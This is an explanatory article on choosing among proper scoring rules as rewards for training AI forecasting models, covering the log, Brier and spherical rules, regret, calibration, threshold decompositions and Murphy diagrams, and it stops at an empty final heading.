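# Choosing among proper scoring rules when training AI forecasters

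## Why honest forecasting leaves the choice of reward open

A scoring rule is a formula that gives a probability forecast a numerical score based on the outcome. Meteorologists developed scoring rules in the mid-twentieth century to grade weather forecasts. Economists and psychologists later used them to elicit people's beliefs, and AI developers now use them as rewards to train language models to predict events. A scoring rule is *proper* if a forecaster gets the highest average reward by reporting the probability it believes. Propriety is a natural first requirement for a training reward because it removes the incentive to exaggerate or hedge.

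Infinitely many scoring rules are proper, so requiring a proper rule does not settle which reward to use. Two rules can both make honesty the best policy and still produce different forecasters. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one language model on the same questions with the same settings, varying only which of five proper rules supplied the reward. The copy trained on the logarithmic rule ended with the most trustworthy percentages, while the copy trained on the Brier rule was best at telling events that would happen from events that would not. The main comparison used one training run per rule, so some of the gap may be chance, but propriety does not imply that the gap should be zero.

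AI forecasters now perform at about the level of the best human forecasters. ForecastBench, a public benchmark, compares them with superforecasters, people who showed unusual accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, several AI systems are statistically indistinguishable from that group. In the 11 August standings for questions taken from prediction markets, the leading system, built by Cassi AI, scored 76.6 and the superforecasters scored 75.6, on a scale where 100 is perfect foresight (Dominus, 2026, *The Copier Line*). Both had seen a market price for each question. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasting, objects in *Not So Fast* mainly that the human forecasts date from 2024. A newer contest also suggests near-parity.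 Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reported in December that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a margin well within chance (p = 0.935).

### How a model learns from resolved questions

Training starts from a question with a known resolution date. One question that Turtel and colleagues used was whether the Trump administration would officially announce by the end of February 2026 that it was suspending or ending its 50% tariffs on Indian goods. The model receives news articles published up to a cutoff, which was 15 January 2026 for this question. It writes out its reasoning and finishes with a probability. A separate resolver, which never sees the forecast, determines the answer from articles published after the cutoff. The scoring rule then converts the probability and the answer into a reward. The reasoning itself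 is not scored, so two attempts at the same question that both end in 12% get the same reward, even if one was careful and the other sloppy.

The model attempts each question several times (eight in this experiment), and each attempt is called a *rollout*. The training algorithm makes rollouts that scored above their group's average more likely in future, and the others less likely. A single reward carries little information, since an event with a 12% chance happens about one time in eight. Over thousands of questions the noise partly averages out, and the model gradually shifts toward the ways of reasoning that score highest under the chosen formula.

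Training rewards can include terms besides the scoring rule. *AlphaBet* (2026), which describes a method for training forecasting agents, combines the Brier rule with a penalty for malformed answers and for calls to tools that do not exist. The penalty is zero for any well-formed answer, whatever probability it contains, so it does not change which probability is best to report.

All the events in such a training set have already happened or not, so the model's forecast cannot change them. The theory of proper scoring depends on forecasts not affecting outcomes. A widely read forecast of a bank run might help to start one, and a forecaster rewarded for accuracy would then have a reason to publish whichever forecast made the outcome easiest to predict, even under a proper scoring rule.

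### Proper and strictly proper rules

Write $p$ for the reported probability, $q$ for the probability the forecaster believes, and $y$ for the outcome, with $y=1$ if the event happens and $y=0$ if it does not. (For a language model, "believes" is shorthand for the probability that its evidence and learned reasoning support.) If the reward is $S(p,y)$, the forecaster expects to earn

$$q\,S(p,1) + (1-q)\,S(p,0).$$

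The rule is proper if, for every belief $q$, no report earns more in expectation than $p=q$. It is *strictly* proper if every other report earns less. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the search for such rules to Glenn Brier, who in 1950 looked for one that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit. They credit John McCarthy with the first clear statement of the condition, in 1956. Much of the statistical literature writes scores as penalties to minimise, which only flips the sign.

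The standard rules for yes-or-no questions, written as rewards, are

$$S_{\log}(p,y) = y\ln p + (1-y)\ln(1-p)$$

$$S_{\text{Brier}}(p,y) = -(p-y)^2$$

$$S_{\text{spherical}}(p,1) = \frac{p}{\sqrt{p^2+(1-p)^2}}, \qquad S_{\text{spherical}}(p,0) = \frac{1-p}{\sqrt{p^2+(1-p)^2}}$$

The logarithmic reward is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. The Brier reward is the squared distance between forecast and outcome, with a minus sign. The spherical reward also starts from the probability given to the actual outcome, and divides it by the length of the forecast seen as an arrow with coordinates $p$ and $1-p$. Their scales differ, but the more telling difference is in how they treat confident mistakes:

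| Forecast and outcome | Logarithmic | Brier | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, event happens | −0.22 | −0.04 | 0.970 |
| 80%, event does not happen | −1.61 | −0.64 | 0.243 |
| 99%, event does not happen | −4.61 | −0.98 | 0.010 |
| 99.9%, event does not happen | −6.91 | −0.998 | 0.001 |

If an event doesn't happen, raising its forecast probability from 99% to 99.9% increases the penalty by 2.3 points under the logarithmic rule and by almost nothing under the other two.

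Two lines of algebra show that the Brier rule is strictly proper. The expected reward is

$$-q(1-p)^2-(1-q)p^2$$

$$=\; -(p-q)^2 - q(1-q).$$

The report $p$ doesn't affect the term $q(1-q)$, and $-(p-q)^2$ is zero at $p=q$ and negative everywhere else. For the logarithmic rule, the slope of the expected reward is $q/p-(1-q)/(1-p)$, which is positive below $p=q$ and negative above it. For the spherical rule, the expected reward is the length of the belief arrow $(q,1-q)$ times the cosine of the angle between that arrow and the report arrow $(p,1-p)$, so it is highest when the two arrows point the same way.

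Simpler rewards tend to fail. Suppose a trainer gives a reward of 1 when the forecast is on the right side of 50% and 0 otherwise. A forecaster who believes 70% expects a reward of 0.7 whether it reports 51%, 70% or 99%. This reward is proper, because no report has a higher expected reward than the honest one, but it is not strictly proper, because other reports do equally well. It therefore gives a model no reason to learn the difference between 51% and 99%.

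Rewarding the forecaster with the probability it placed on the actual outcome is worse. If its belief is 70%, the honest report scores $0.7\times0.7+0.3\times0.3=0.58$ on average, while a report of 100% scores 0.70. In *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds show that under absolute error, which is equivalent, the best report is always 0% or 100%, except at a belief of exactly 50%, where every report ties.

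A trainer can multiply a proper reward by a positive constant, or add an amount that depends only on the outcome, without changing the incentives. Other transformations can make the reward improper. ForecastBench publishes its results as a Brier Index, which is one minus the square root of the average Brier score, as a percentage. The index is not strictly proper, although Kučinskas and colleagues call it so on the ground that it rises whenever the Brier score falls. On a single question it reduces to $1-|p-y|$, which favours exaggerated forecasts. The distortion shrinks when the score is averaged over many independent questions, so the index is a reasonable way to display a leaderboard. As a reward for individual forecasts, it would teach a model to answer 0% or 100%.

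Under the logarithmic rule, a forecast of 0% for an event that happens scores minus infinity, which no training run can use, so developers put a floor under the probabilities. *AlphaBet* notes that its floored version is no longer exactly proper. This can happen if, for example, developers give the probabilities of "yes" and "no" separate floors of 0.001. A forecaster who believes the probability of "yes" is 0.2% then expects a higher score from reporting 0% (−0.0138) than from reporting honestly (−0.0144), because the floor limits the loss if the event happens and a report of 0% gets the full reward if it doesn't. Turtel and colleagues clip the forecast itself to between 0.1% and 99.9%. Under clipping, no report has a higher expected score than the honest one, though all reports below 0.1% score the same.

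### Regret, calibration and discrimination

A truthful forecaster can still be wrong. To measure how wrong, let the true probability be the share of cases in which the event would occur among all questions with the same evidence. *Regret* is the expected cost of using the forecast minus the expected cost of using the true probability, where cost is the reward with its sign reversed. If the true probability is 30% and the forecast is 40%, the expected Brier cost is 0.22. The true probability would itself have cost 0.21, because the outcome is uncertain and nobody could do better. The regret is the remaining 0.01, which is the squared error $(0.4-0.3)^2$. Under the logarithmic rule the same forecast has a regret of

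$$0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.4}+0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.6}\approx 0.022.$$

Regret requires knowing the true probability, which real questions never reveal. Researchers therefore also look at two properties that they can estimate from outcomes.

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Suppose a model answers 20% on 60 questions, of which 18 resolve yes, and 70% on 40 questions, of which 28 resolve yes. In the first group, the events happened 30% of the time, 10 percentage points more often than stated. In the second, they happened 70% of the time, exactly as stated. The usual summary, expected calibration error, is the average of these gaps weighted by group size, which here is $0.6\times0.10+0.4\times0=0.06$.

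*Discrimination* is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. Suppose a model gave 80% and 40% to two events that happened, and 50% and 10% to two that did not. Pairing each event that happened with each that did not gives four pairs, and the model ranked all of them correctly except 40% against 50%. The standard measure of discrimination is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is 0.75 here and would be 0.5 for guessing.

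A model can be well calibrated without ranking questions well, and it can rank them well without being calibrated. In the test set that Turtel and colleagues used, 28.5% of the questions resolved yes. A forecaster who answered 28.5% every time would have a calibration error of zero but an AUC of 0.5, so its forecasts would be nearly useless for telling likely events from unlikely ones. Its average Brier score would be 0.204, which is better than the 0.25 that *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) gives for always answering 50%. Dividing all four forecasts in the AUC example by ten would leave the AUC at 0.75 but ruin the calibration. Neither measure would therefore work as a reward by itself. Strictly proper rules respond to both qualities, but they differ in how much weight they give to each.

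### Agreement about the truth, disagreement about errors

If a model could match the true probability on every question, perfect training would produce the same forecasts under any strictly proper rule, because each rule gives its highest expected reward only when the forecast equals the true probability. Waghmare and Ziegel give a general version for forecasts that vary with the evidence, in which the expected score is best only when the forecast equals the true probability for practically every body of evidence that can arise.

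Actual models fall short of this because they have limited capacity, train on a finite set of questions, and stop training at some point. The choice of rule then matters because their forecasts are all wrong to some degree, and different rules can rank them differently. Suppose the true probability for a class of questions is 10%, and forecaster A believes and reports 1% while forecaster B believes and reports 22%.

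| Rule | Regret of A (says 1%) | Regret of B (says 22%) | Better forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.144 | 0.050 | B |
| Brier | 0.0081 | 0.0144 | A |
| Spherical | 0.0046 | 0.0122 | A |

Brier regret depends only on a forecast's distance from the true probability, so A, which is nine percentage points off, does better than B, which is twelve off. Ratios matter more under the logarithmic rule. A gave the event a tenth of its real chance, and it loses 4.6 points on the one question in ten where the event happens. Both forecasters report what they believe, and neither could raise the reward it expects by reporting anything else.

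Collecting more questions would not resolve the disagreement. Over a million questions of this kind, A would average a better Brier score (about 0.098 against B's 0.104, where lower is better), but B would average a better logarithmic score (about 0.38 against A's 0.47). Waghmare and Ziegel show that proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with infinite data. They consider this unavoidable and conclude that the choice of rule has to depend on the application. The same problem affects the ForecastBench standings, which use a Brier score adjusted for question difficulty. Parity with superforecasters there means parity on that measure, and an AI system and a group of people with equal Brier scores could still have quite different logarithmic scores.

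Training makes the same comparison between possible versions of one model. If the model's limits mean it must err like either A or B, the Brier reward favours A's error and the logarithmic reward favours B's. Which error does more harm depends on who uses the forecast. Someone who takes precautions whenever a risk exceeds 5% should take them here, and would do so on B's forecast but not on A's. Someone whose precautions are worth the cost only when the risk exceeds 15% should not take them here, and would waste money by following B's forecast.

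## Every proper rule as a weighted sum of simple decisions

A person who takes precautions whenever a risk exceeds 5% uses a forecast only to tell whether the risk is above or below 5%. The person's losses from following bad forecasts form a proper score, though a crude one. Weighted sums of these losses across people with different thresholds produce the Brier rule, the logarithmic rule and essentially every other proper rule for yes-or-no questions. The rules differ only in the weight given to each threshold.

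### One user, one threshold

Suppose a farmer can protect a crop from frost for $500, and a frost would destroy $10,000 worth of the crop if it were unprotected. If she protects it and no frost comes, she has wasted $500. If she leaves it unprotected and frost comes, she is $9,500 worse off than if she had protected it. At a 5% probability of frost, the two mistakes cost her the same on average (0.95 × $500 and 0.05 × $9,500 are both $475). Above 5% she should protect the crop, and below 5% she should leave it unprotected.

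Only the ratio of the two costs matters for this decision, so we can divide both by their sum, which gives 0.05 and 0.95. In general, let a needless action cost $t$ and a missed event cost $1-t$, and let $q$ now stand for the true probability. Acting has an expected cost of $t(1-q)$, and not acting has an expected cost of $(1-t)q$. The difference is

$$t(1-q)-(1-t)q = t-q,$$

so acting is cheaper when $q$ is above $t$ and more expensive when $q$ is below it. The number $t$ is therefore both the relative cost of a needless action and the user's best *decision threshold*. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, identify it with the cost-loss ratio of a classical decision model. For the farmer, this is the price of protection divided by the loss it prevents.

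The user does not know $q$ and relies on a forecast $p$, acting when $p$ reaches $t$. The cost that results is the *elementary score*:

$$C_t(p,y)=\begin{cases} t & \text{if } p\ge t \text{ and } y=0 \quad\text{(needless action)}\\ 1-t & \text{if } p<t \text{ and } y=1 \quad\text{(missed event)}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Authors differ on what the user does when the forecast exactly equals the threshold, but this makes no practical difference. They also scale the score differently. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) doubles it, so that at $t=1/2$ the average score is the share of questions on which the forecast fell on the wrong side of 50%.

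With its sign reversed, the elementary score is a proper reward. A forecaster that reports its belief leads the user to the action with the lower expected cost under that belief, so no other report has a higher expected reward. The score is not strictly proper, because every report on the same side of $t$ leads to the same action. The earlier reward for being on the right side of 50% is the case $t=1/2$ on a different scale.

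The regret has a simple form. If the forecast and the true probability lie on the same side of the threshold, the user makes the right choice and the regret is zero. If the threshold lies between them, the user takes the wrong action, and the extra cost is the difference calculated above:

$$R_t(p,q)=\begin{cases}|t-q| & \text{if } t \text{ lies between } p \text{ and } q\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

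Once the forecast is on the wrong side of the threshold, its distance from the truth no longer matters. If the true chance of frost is 30%, the farmer leaves her crop unprotected whether the forecast is 4% or 0.1%, and her average loss is 0.25 on this scale, or $2,500, in both cases. A forecast of 6% costs her nothing. A neighbour with a threshold of 29% who follows the 4% forecast also makes the wrong choice, but he loses only 0.01 because his two options are almost equally good.

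### Adding up the users

Suppose five users with thresholds of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% all receive a forecast of 40%. The first two act and the other three do not. If the event does not happen, the two who acted lose 0.1 and 0.3. If it happens, the three who did not act lose 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The average loss over all five users is 0.08 if the event does not happen and 0.18 if it does, which is exactly half the Brier scores of 0.16 and 0.36 for a 40% forecast. With these five users the match is exact only for forecasts that are multiples of 20%, but it is exact for every forecast when users are spread evenly over all thresholds.

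Other rules come from spreading the users unevenly. Let the *weight function* $w(t)$ be the emphasis on threshold $t$. The total cost is

$$C(p,y)=\int_0^1 C_t(p,y)\,w(t)\,dt,$$

which splits by outcome into

$$C(p,0)=\int_0^p t\,w(t)\,dt, \qquad C(p,1)=\int_p^1 (1-t)\,w(t)\,dt.$$

If the event does not happen, users with thresholds below the forecast lose, since they acted unnecessarily. If it happens, users with thresholds above the forecast lose. Setting $w(t)=2$ gives losses of $p^2$ and $(1-p)^2$ in these two cases, which is the Brier rule. Setting $w(t)=1/(t(1-t))$ gives $-\ln(1-p)$ and $-\ln p$, which is the logarithmic rule.

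Any such sum is proper if no weight is negative, because an honest report minimises every user's expected cost. The rule is strictly proper if every interval of thresholds has positive weight, because any dishonest report then raises the expected cost for some users whose decisions carry weight in the sum.

The converse is less obvious. Every proper rule, apart from some technical exceptions, is a sum of this kind. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, give a short derivation for smooth rules. A forecaster who believes $q$ and reports $p$ expects a cost of $(1-q)\,C(p,0)+q\,C(p,1)$. If the rule is proper, this is lowest at $p=q$, so its slope there is zero. Writing a prime for the slope with respect to the forecast,

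$$(1-q)\,C'(q,0)+q\,C'(q,1)=0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{C'(q,0)}{q}=-\frac{C'(q,1)}{1-q}.$$

Call this common value $w(q)$. Then $C'(p,0)=p\,w(p)$ and $C'(p,1)=-(1-p)\,w(p)$. These are the slopes of the two integrals above, so the rule equals the weighted sum, apart from constants that depend only on the outcome. The weights also cannot be negative. Given these two slopes, the expected cost has slope $(p-q)\,w(p)$ at any report $p$. If $w$ were negative around some belief, a forecaster with that belief could lower its expected cost by moving its report away from it, and the rule would not be proper.

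The same algebra gives the weights of any smooth rule. The weight $w(t)$ is the rate at which the gap between the two rewards, the reward if the event happens minus the reward if it does not, grows as the forecast rises through $t$. Under the logarithmic rule the gap is $\ln(p/(1-p))$, which grows by 2.31 between forecasts of 0.1% and 1% and by 2.20 between 25% and 75%. Under the Brier rule the gap is $2p-1$, which grows by 0.018 over the first range and by 1 over the second.

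The weight on a threshold is the total amount at stake for users with that threshold, so one user with $10,000 at risk counts as much as ten with $1,000 each. These users are imaginary, and the real users of a forecast may have different thresholds.

### From classroom tests to forecast rankings

The result grew out of educational testing. Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966), in *Admissible Probability Measurement Procedures*, wanted to score students who answer test questions with probabilities. For questions with two possible answers, they derived the necessary and sufficient condition for honest reporting to be a student's only best strategy, and gave a method for generating almost unlimited numbers of such rules. Buja and colleagues trace the slope condition above to this paper.

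In 1971 the statistician Leonard Savage described the same rules through a convex function, a curve that bends upward. The regret is the height of the curve at the true probability above the tangent drawn at the forecast. The weight function is the curve's second derivative, which measures how sharply it bends. For the Brier rule, the curve is $t^2$ and the weight is 2 everywhere. Reid and Williamson (2009), in *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments*, consider weight functions the more intuitive description. They also point out that two rules with the same weights have the same regrets, whereas different curves can describe the same regrets. For instance, adding a straight line to a curve doesn't change the regrets.

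Schervish proved the most general version in *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989). His weights can be concentrated on a single threshold, so his version includes rules whose rewards jump, such as the elementary scores themselves. According to Pruss (2026), in *A Simple Integral Representation of Single-Event Scoring Rules*, Schervish needed a single integral for rules that are continuous from the left and a sum of integrals for the rest. Pruss gives a formula that assumes no continuity. A trainer can choose any reward for the case where the event happens, as long as it never falls as the forecast rises and is finite for forecasts strictly between 0% and 100%. That choice determines the reward for the other case, up to a constant and an optional extra penalty for a forecast of exactly 100%.

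Buja and colleagues interpreted the formula in terms of losses from mistaken decisions. Ehm and colleagues extended the formula from probabilities to forecasts of averages and quantiles. They also showed that, once the total weight is fixed, an elementary score is not the average of any two other proper rules. *Accuracy, Estimates, and Representation Results* (2024) extends Schervish's formula from degrees of belief to estimates of numerical quantities. The main consequence for comparing forecasters is that one who does at least as well as another at every threshold also does at least as well under every proper rule. Murphy diagrams are based on this result.

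### The weights of the standard rules

The logarithmic rule's weight, $1/(t(1-t))$, grows so fast near 0 and 1 that its total is infinite. Comparing how each rule distributes its weight therefore requires cut-offs near both ends. The table shows the percentage of each rule's weight in four ranges of the decision threshold between 0.1% and 99.9%, the limits to which Turtel and colleagues clip their forecasts.

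| Rule | Weight $w(t)$, up to scale | 0.1–1% | 1–25% | 25–75% | 75–99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spherical | $(t^2+(1-t)^2)^{-3/2}$ | 0.5 | 18 | 63 | 18 |
| Brier | constant | 0.9 | 24 | 50 | 25 |
| Logarithmic | $1/(t(1-t))$ | 17 | 25 | 16 | 42 |
| Boosting | $(t(1-t))^{-3/2}$ | 34 | 14 | 4 | 48 |
| Beta(2,8) | $t(1-t)^7$ | 0.3 | 70 | 30 | under 0.1 |

The logarithmic rule gives slightly more weight to thresholds below 1% than to the middle half of the scale. The Brier rule gives that middle half more than fifty times as much weight as the thresholds below 1%. The spherical rule favors the middle even more, with almost three times as much weight at 50% as at either end. The boosting rule is implicit in boosting, a machine-learning method that combines many weak classifiers into a strong one. This rule puts about a third of its weight below 1% and another third above 99%. Buja and colleagues,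 who worked out its weights, suspect that boosting succeeds despite this rule rather than because of it.

All the rules in the table except the spherical belong to the Beta family, which Buja and colleagues introduced. Its weights have the form

$$w(t)=t^{a-1}(1-t)^{b-1}.$$

Brier is the case $a=b=1$, the logarithmic rule is $a=b=0$ and boosting is $a=b=-\tfrac12$. Raising $a$ and $b$ while keeping $a/(a+b)$ fixed concentrates the weight around the threshold $a/(a+b)$, and in the limit all the weight falls on the user with that threshold. A trainer can choose a shape for the weight and integrate to get the reward. With $a=b=2$, for example, the penalty for a forecast of $p$ is $p^3/3-p^4/4$ if the event does not happen, and the same expression with $1-p$ in place of $p$ if it does.

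The last row of the table shows why the weights are worth calculating. People often describe Beta(2,8), which has an average threshold of 20%, as favouring low probabilities, and it does favour most of them. When both rules are scaled to the same total weight, Beta(2,8) puts more weight than Brier on every threshold between about 1.5% and 38%, and 3.5 times as much at its peak of 12.5%. Below about 1.5% it puts less weight than Brier, falling to none at zero. A forecaster of one-in-a-thousand disasters would therefore be trained with less emphasis on them under Beta(2,8) than under Brier.

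The logarithmic rule's infinite weight near the ends has drawn criticism. In a 1998 passage that Dimitriadis and colleagues quote, the economist Reinhard Selten argued that the rule treats it as "an unforgivable sin" to give zero probability to something extremely improbable, a value judgment he found unacceptable. The penalty can reverse a ranking, as it did when Dimitriadis and colleagues compared forecasts of whether a solar flare would occur the next day. The Korean Space Weather Agency had a better average Brier score than Trinity College Dublin (0.184 against 0.193, where lower is better). Under the logarithmic rule, Dublin scored 0.587 and the Korean agency scored infinity, because at least one of its forecasts gave zero probability to what then occurred.

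Selten describes the rule accurately, but the Brier rule also reflects a value judgment. Saying 0.1% when the true probability is 1% adds only a twentieth as much to the expected Brier penalty as saying 46% when it is 50%. That is reasonable for someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, but not for someone deciding whether a dam needs reinforcing.

### Equal errors with unequal costs

Adding up the users' regrets gives the regret under the whole rule:

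$$R(p,q)=\left|\int_p^q |t-q|\,w(t)\,dt\right|.$$

Only thresholds between the forecast and the true probability contribute, because people with other thresholds make the right decision anyway. Among the people who are misled, those with thresholds furthest from the true probability lose the most. The outer absolute value bars keep the result positive when the forecast is too high. With $w(t)=2$, the integral is $(p-q)^2$, the squared error.

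Two forecasts are each four percentage points too low. One is 1% when the true probability is 5%, and the other is 46% when the true probability is 50%. The scales of the rules are arbitrary, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

| Error | Brier regret | Logarithmic regret | Spherical regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says 1%, truth is 5% | 0.0016 | 0.0413 | 0.0009 |
| Says 46%, truth is 50% | 0.0016 | 0.0032 | 0.0023 |

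The Brier rule penalizes the two errors equally. The logarithmic rule penalizes the first about 13 times as much as the second, and the spherical rule penalizes the second about 2.6 times as much as the first. The first forecast misleads users with thresholds between 1% and 5%, where the logarithmic weight falls from 101 to 21. The second misleads users with thresholds between 46% and 50%, where that weight is about 4. A model that could correct only one error would improve its score more by correcting the first under the logarithmic rule and the second under the spherical rule.

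Buja and colleagues note that the integral is close to $\tfrac12 w(q)(p-q)^2$ for small errors, so every smooth rule with positive weight near the truth behaves there like the Brier rule multiplied by a local factor. The approximation works for the error near 50%, where it gives 0.0032. For the error near 5%, it gives 0.017, less than half the correct figure, because the logarithmic weight grows almost fivefold between 5% and 1%. When the probability is small, even an error of a few percentage points can be too large for the approximation.

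The integral also explains why the logarithmic and Brier rules rank the earlier forecasters A and B differently. A said 1% and B said 22% when the true probability was 10%, so A misleads users with thresholds between 1% and 10%, and B misleads users with thresholds between 10% and 22%. The Brier rule weights all thresholds equally, so it ranks B worse because B's range is wider. The logarithmic rule puts enough weight on the lowest thresholds to rank A worse.

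If both forecasts had erred in the same direction, no proper rule could have ranked the one further from the truth higher. Ehm and colleagues call this property order sensitivity. It holds because, when the true probability is below 22%, a forecast of 30% misleads everyone whom a forecast of 22% misleads, and some others. For a single true probability, proper rules can give opposite rankings only when one forecast is too high and the other too low. Across questions with different true probabilities, they can disagree even when every error is in the same direction, as the table shows.

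### Why three outcomes are harder

Some users of a yes-or-no forecast have more than two options. As the risk of a flood rises, a shopkeeper might first move the stock upstairs and then, at a higher risk, also hire pumps. If the best thresholds for these steps are 5% and 30%, the shopkeeper's regret is the sum of the regrets of two simple users with those thresholds and suitable stakes. The decomposition works because the probability of one event is a single number, and each switch between options happens at one value of it.

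With three possible outcomes, a forecast is a point in a triangle. A user with two options divides the triangle with a straight line. A user with three options may divide it into three regions that meet in the middle, with borders shaped like a Y. Lines that cross the whole triangle can't combine to form a Y, so no collection of two-option users is equivalent to this one. More options and outcomes allow more intricate patterns. One parameter, the threshold, is enough for two outcomes, but *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) proves that with four or more outcomes, no smoothly varying family with a finite number of parameters can generate all bounded proper rules.

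Treating each outcome as a separate yes-or-no question does not avoid the problem either. Kleinberg and colleagues construct a forecaster for three equally common outcomes. Its probabilities are perfectly calibrated for each outcome separately, so when it gives the first outcome a probability of two-thirds, for example, that outcome occurs two-thirds of the time. Yet whenever it gives the three outcomes probabilities of two-thirds, one-third and zero, in that order, the second outcome occurs. In their example, a user chooses between two options. The first pays 3, 6 or 5 depending on the outcome, and the second pays 5, 3 or 0. Always taking the first option earns the user 4.67 per round on average. Following the forecasts earns only 4.33, because the user switches to the second option only when the second outcome is about to occur.

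The usual three-outcome versions of the logarithmic and Brier rules are both sums of yes-or-no rules, one for each outcome. The forecaster's average loss is 0.64 under the logarithmic rule and 0.44 under the Brier rule, compared with 1.10 and 0.67 for giving every outcome a probability of one-third. Both rules make the forecasts look useful, even though this user would do better to ignore them.

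## Murphy diagrams: comparing forecasters at every threshold

One forecaster *dominates* another if its users' average loss is no higher at any decision threshold. It then does at least as well under every proper scoring rule. A *Murphy diagram* tests for dominance by plotting each forecaster's average elementary score against the threshold as a *Murphy curve*. Ehm and colleagues named the diagram after the meteorologist Allan Murphy, who published similar plots in 1977. They recommend it for forecasts that serve many different users, or users whose losses are unknown or confidential.

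### Building a curve

The earlier AUC example had four forecasts: 80% and 40% for two events that happened, and 50% and 10% for two that did not. A user with a threshold of 30% acts on every forecast except the 10%. One of those actions is needless and costs 0.3, so the average cost over the four questions is 0.075. A user with a threshold of 60% acts only on the 80% forecast and misses the event that had a forecast of 40%. That mistake costs 0.4, or 0.10 per question. The same calculation at every threshold $t$ gives the whole curve:

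| Decision threshold | Mistakes | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | two needless actions | $t/2$ |
| 10–40% | one needless action | $t/4$ |
| 40–50% | one needless action, one missed event | $1/4$ |
| 50–80% | one missed event | $(1-t)/4$ |
| Above 80% | two missed events | $(1-t)/2$ |

The curve is made of straight segments, with a jump at each forecast. When the threshold rises past the 40% forecast, the user stops acting on an event that happened, and the average cost jumps from 0.10 to 0.25. When it rises past the 50% forecast, the user stops acting on an event that did not happen, and the average cost drops from 0.25 to 0.125.

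The height of the curve at each threshold is the average loss per question for a user with that threshold, in units where the losses from a needless action and a missed event add up to 1. For the farmer, whose threshold is 5% and whose two costs add up to $10,000, the height of 0.025 means an average loss of $250 per decision. The area under the curve is 0.0825, half the average Brier score of 0.165, because the Brier rule gives every threshold a weight of 2. For any other rule, the average score is the area under the curve after multiplying it by that rule's weight function $w(t)$.

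Two simple strategies, always acting and never acting, give a baseline for judging whether a Murphy curve is low. If a share $r$ of the events happen, the average loss per question at threshold $t$ is $t(1-r)$ for always acting and $(1-t)r$ for never acting. The lower of these two lines at each threshold is the Murphy curve of a forecaster who answers $r$ every time. In the four-question example, a user with a threshold of 45% loses an average of 0.25 per question by following the forecasts but only 0.225 by always acting. Following the forecasts therefore leaves this user worse off, even though their average Brier score is better than the 0.25 that a constant answer of 50% would get.

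A forecaster who knows the true probabilities has the lowest attainable curve. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) plots this curve in its diagrams for a system that decides whether to release an answer or send it to a human reviewer. These diagrams penalize every review, including those that catch a fault, whereas the elementary score penalizes a review only if it was needless. This raises all the curves by the same amount at any given threshold, so it does not affect comparisons between forecasters.

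### Two calibrated forecasters whose curves cross

Suppose that events come in four equally common kinds, with true probabilities of 2%, 18%, 40% and 60%. Two new forecasters, again called A and B, can each recognize only some of the differences. A can tell the first two kinds apart but cannot distinguish the last two. B can tell the last two apart but cannot distinguish the first two. Each reports the average probability of the kinds it cannot distinguish:

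| True probability | 2% | 18% | 40% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A says | 2% | 18% | 50% | 50% |
| B says | 10% | 10% | 40% | 60% |

Both forecasters are truthful and perfectly calibrated. They also discriminate almost equally well, with an AUC of 0.762 for A and 0.768 for B.

A is wrong by 10 percentage points on half the questions, so its average Brier regret is $(0.1^2+0.1^2)/4=0.0050$. B is wrong by 8 points on the other half, so its average is $(0.08^2+0.08^2)/4=0.0032$. Under the logarithmic rule, A's regret is 0.020 on each of the two kinds of question it confuses. B's is 0.051 on events with a true probability of 2% and 0.029 on those with 18%. The following table shows the averages over all four kinds of question.

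| Rule | Regret of A | Regret of B | Better forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.0050 | 0.0032 | B |
| Logarithmic | 0.010 | 0.020 | A |
| Spherical | 0.0070 | 0.0022 | B |

The Murphy diagram shows where the disagreement comes from. Subtracting the lowest attainable curve from each forecaster's curve gives that forecaster's average regret at each threshold. A's regret is zero up to a threshold of 40%, rises in a straight line to 0.025 at 50%, and falls in a straight line back to zero at 60%. A user with a threshold of 45% should not act on events with a 40% chance but does so because A says 50%, losing 0.05 on each of these questions, which make up a quarter of the total. B's regret has the same shape, rising from zero at 2% to 0.020 at 10% and returning to zero at 18%. Users with thresholds between 18% and 40%, or above 60%, do as well with either forecaster as they would with the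 true probabilities.

The areas of A's and B's tents are 0.0025 and 0.0016, each half the forecaster's Brier regret. B's tent is smaller, so a rule ranks A higher only if it gives the thresholds under B's tent at least 1.56 times as much weight, on average, as those under A's. Each average counts thresholds in proportion to the tent's height there. The ratio of these average weights is 1 for the Brier rule, about 3.1 for the logarithmic rule and about 0.5 for the spherical rule.

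Even when two curves cross, they can still determine the ranking under some rules. Delong and Wüthrich (2026), in *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination*, derive limited forms of dominance for calibrated forecasts whose curves cross only once. In this example, A is better at low thresholds and B at high ones, and B wins when all thresholds count equally. Shifting weight from low thresholds to high ones can only help B, so B beats A under every rule whose weight function never falls as the threshold rises. The logarithmic rule doesn't qualify because its weight falls steeply between 0 and 50%.

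### When one forecaster dominates another

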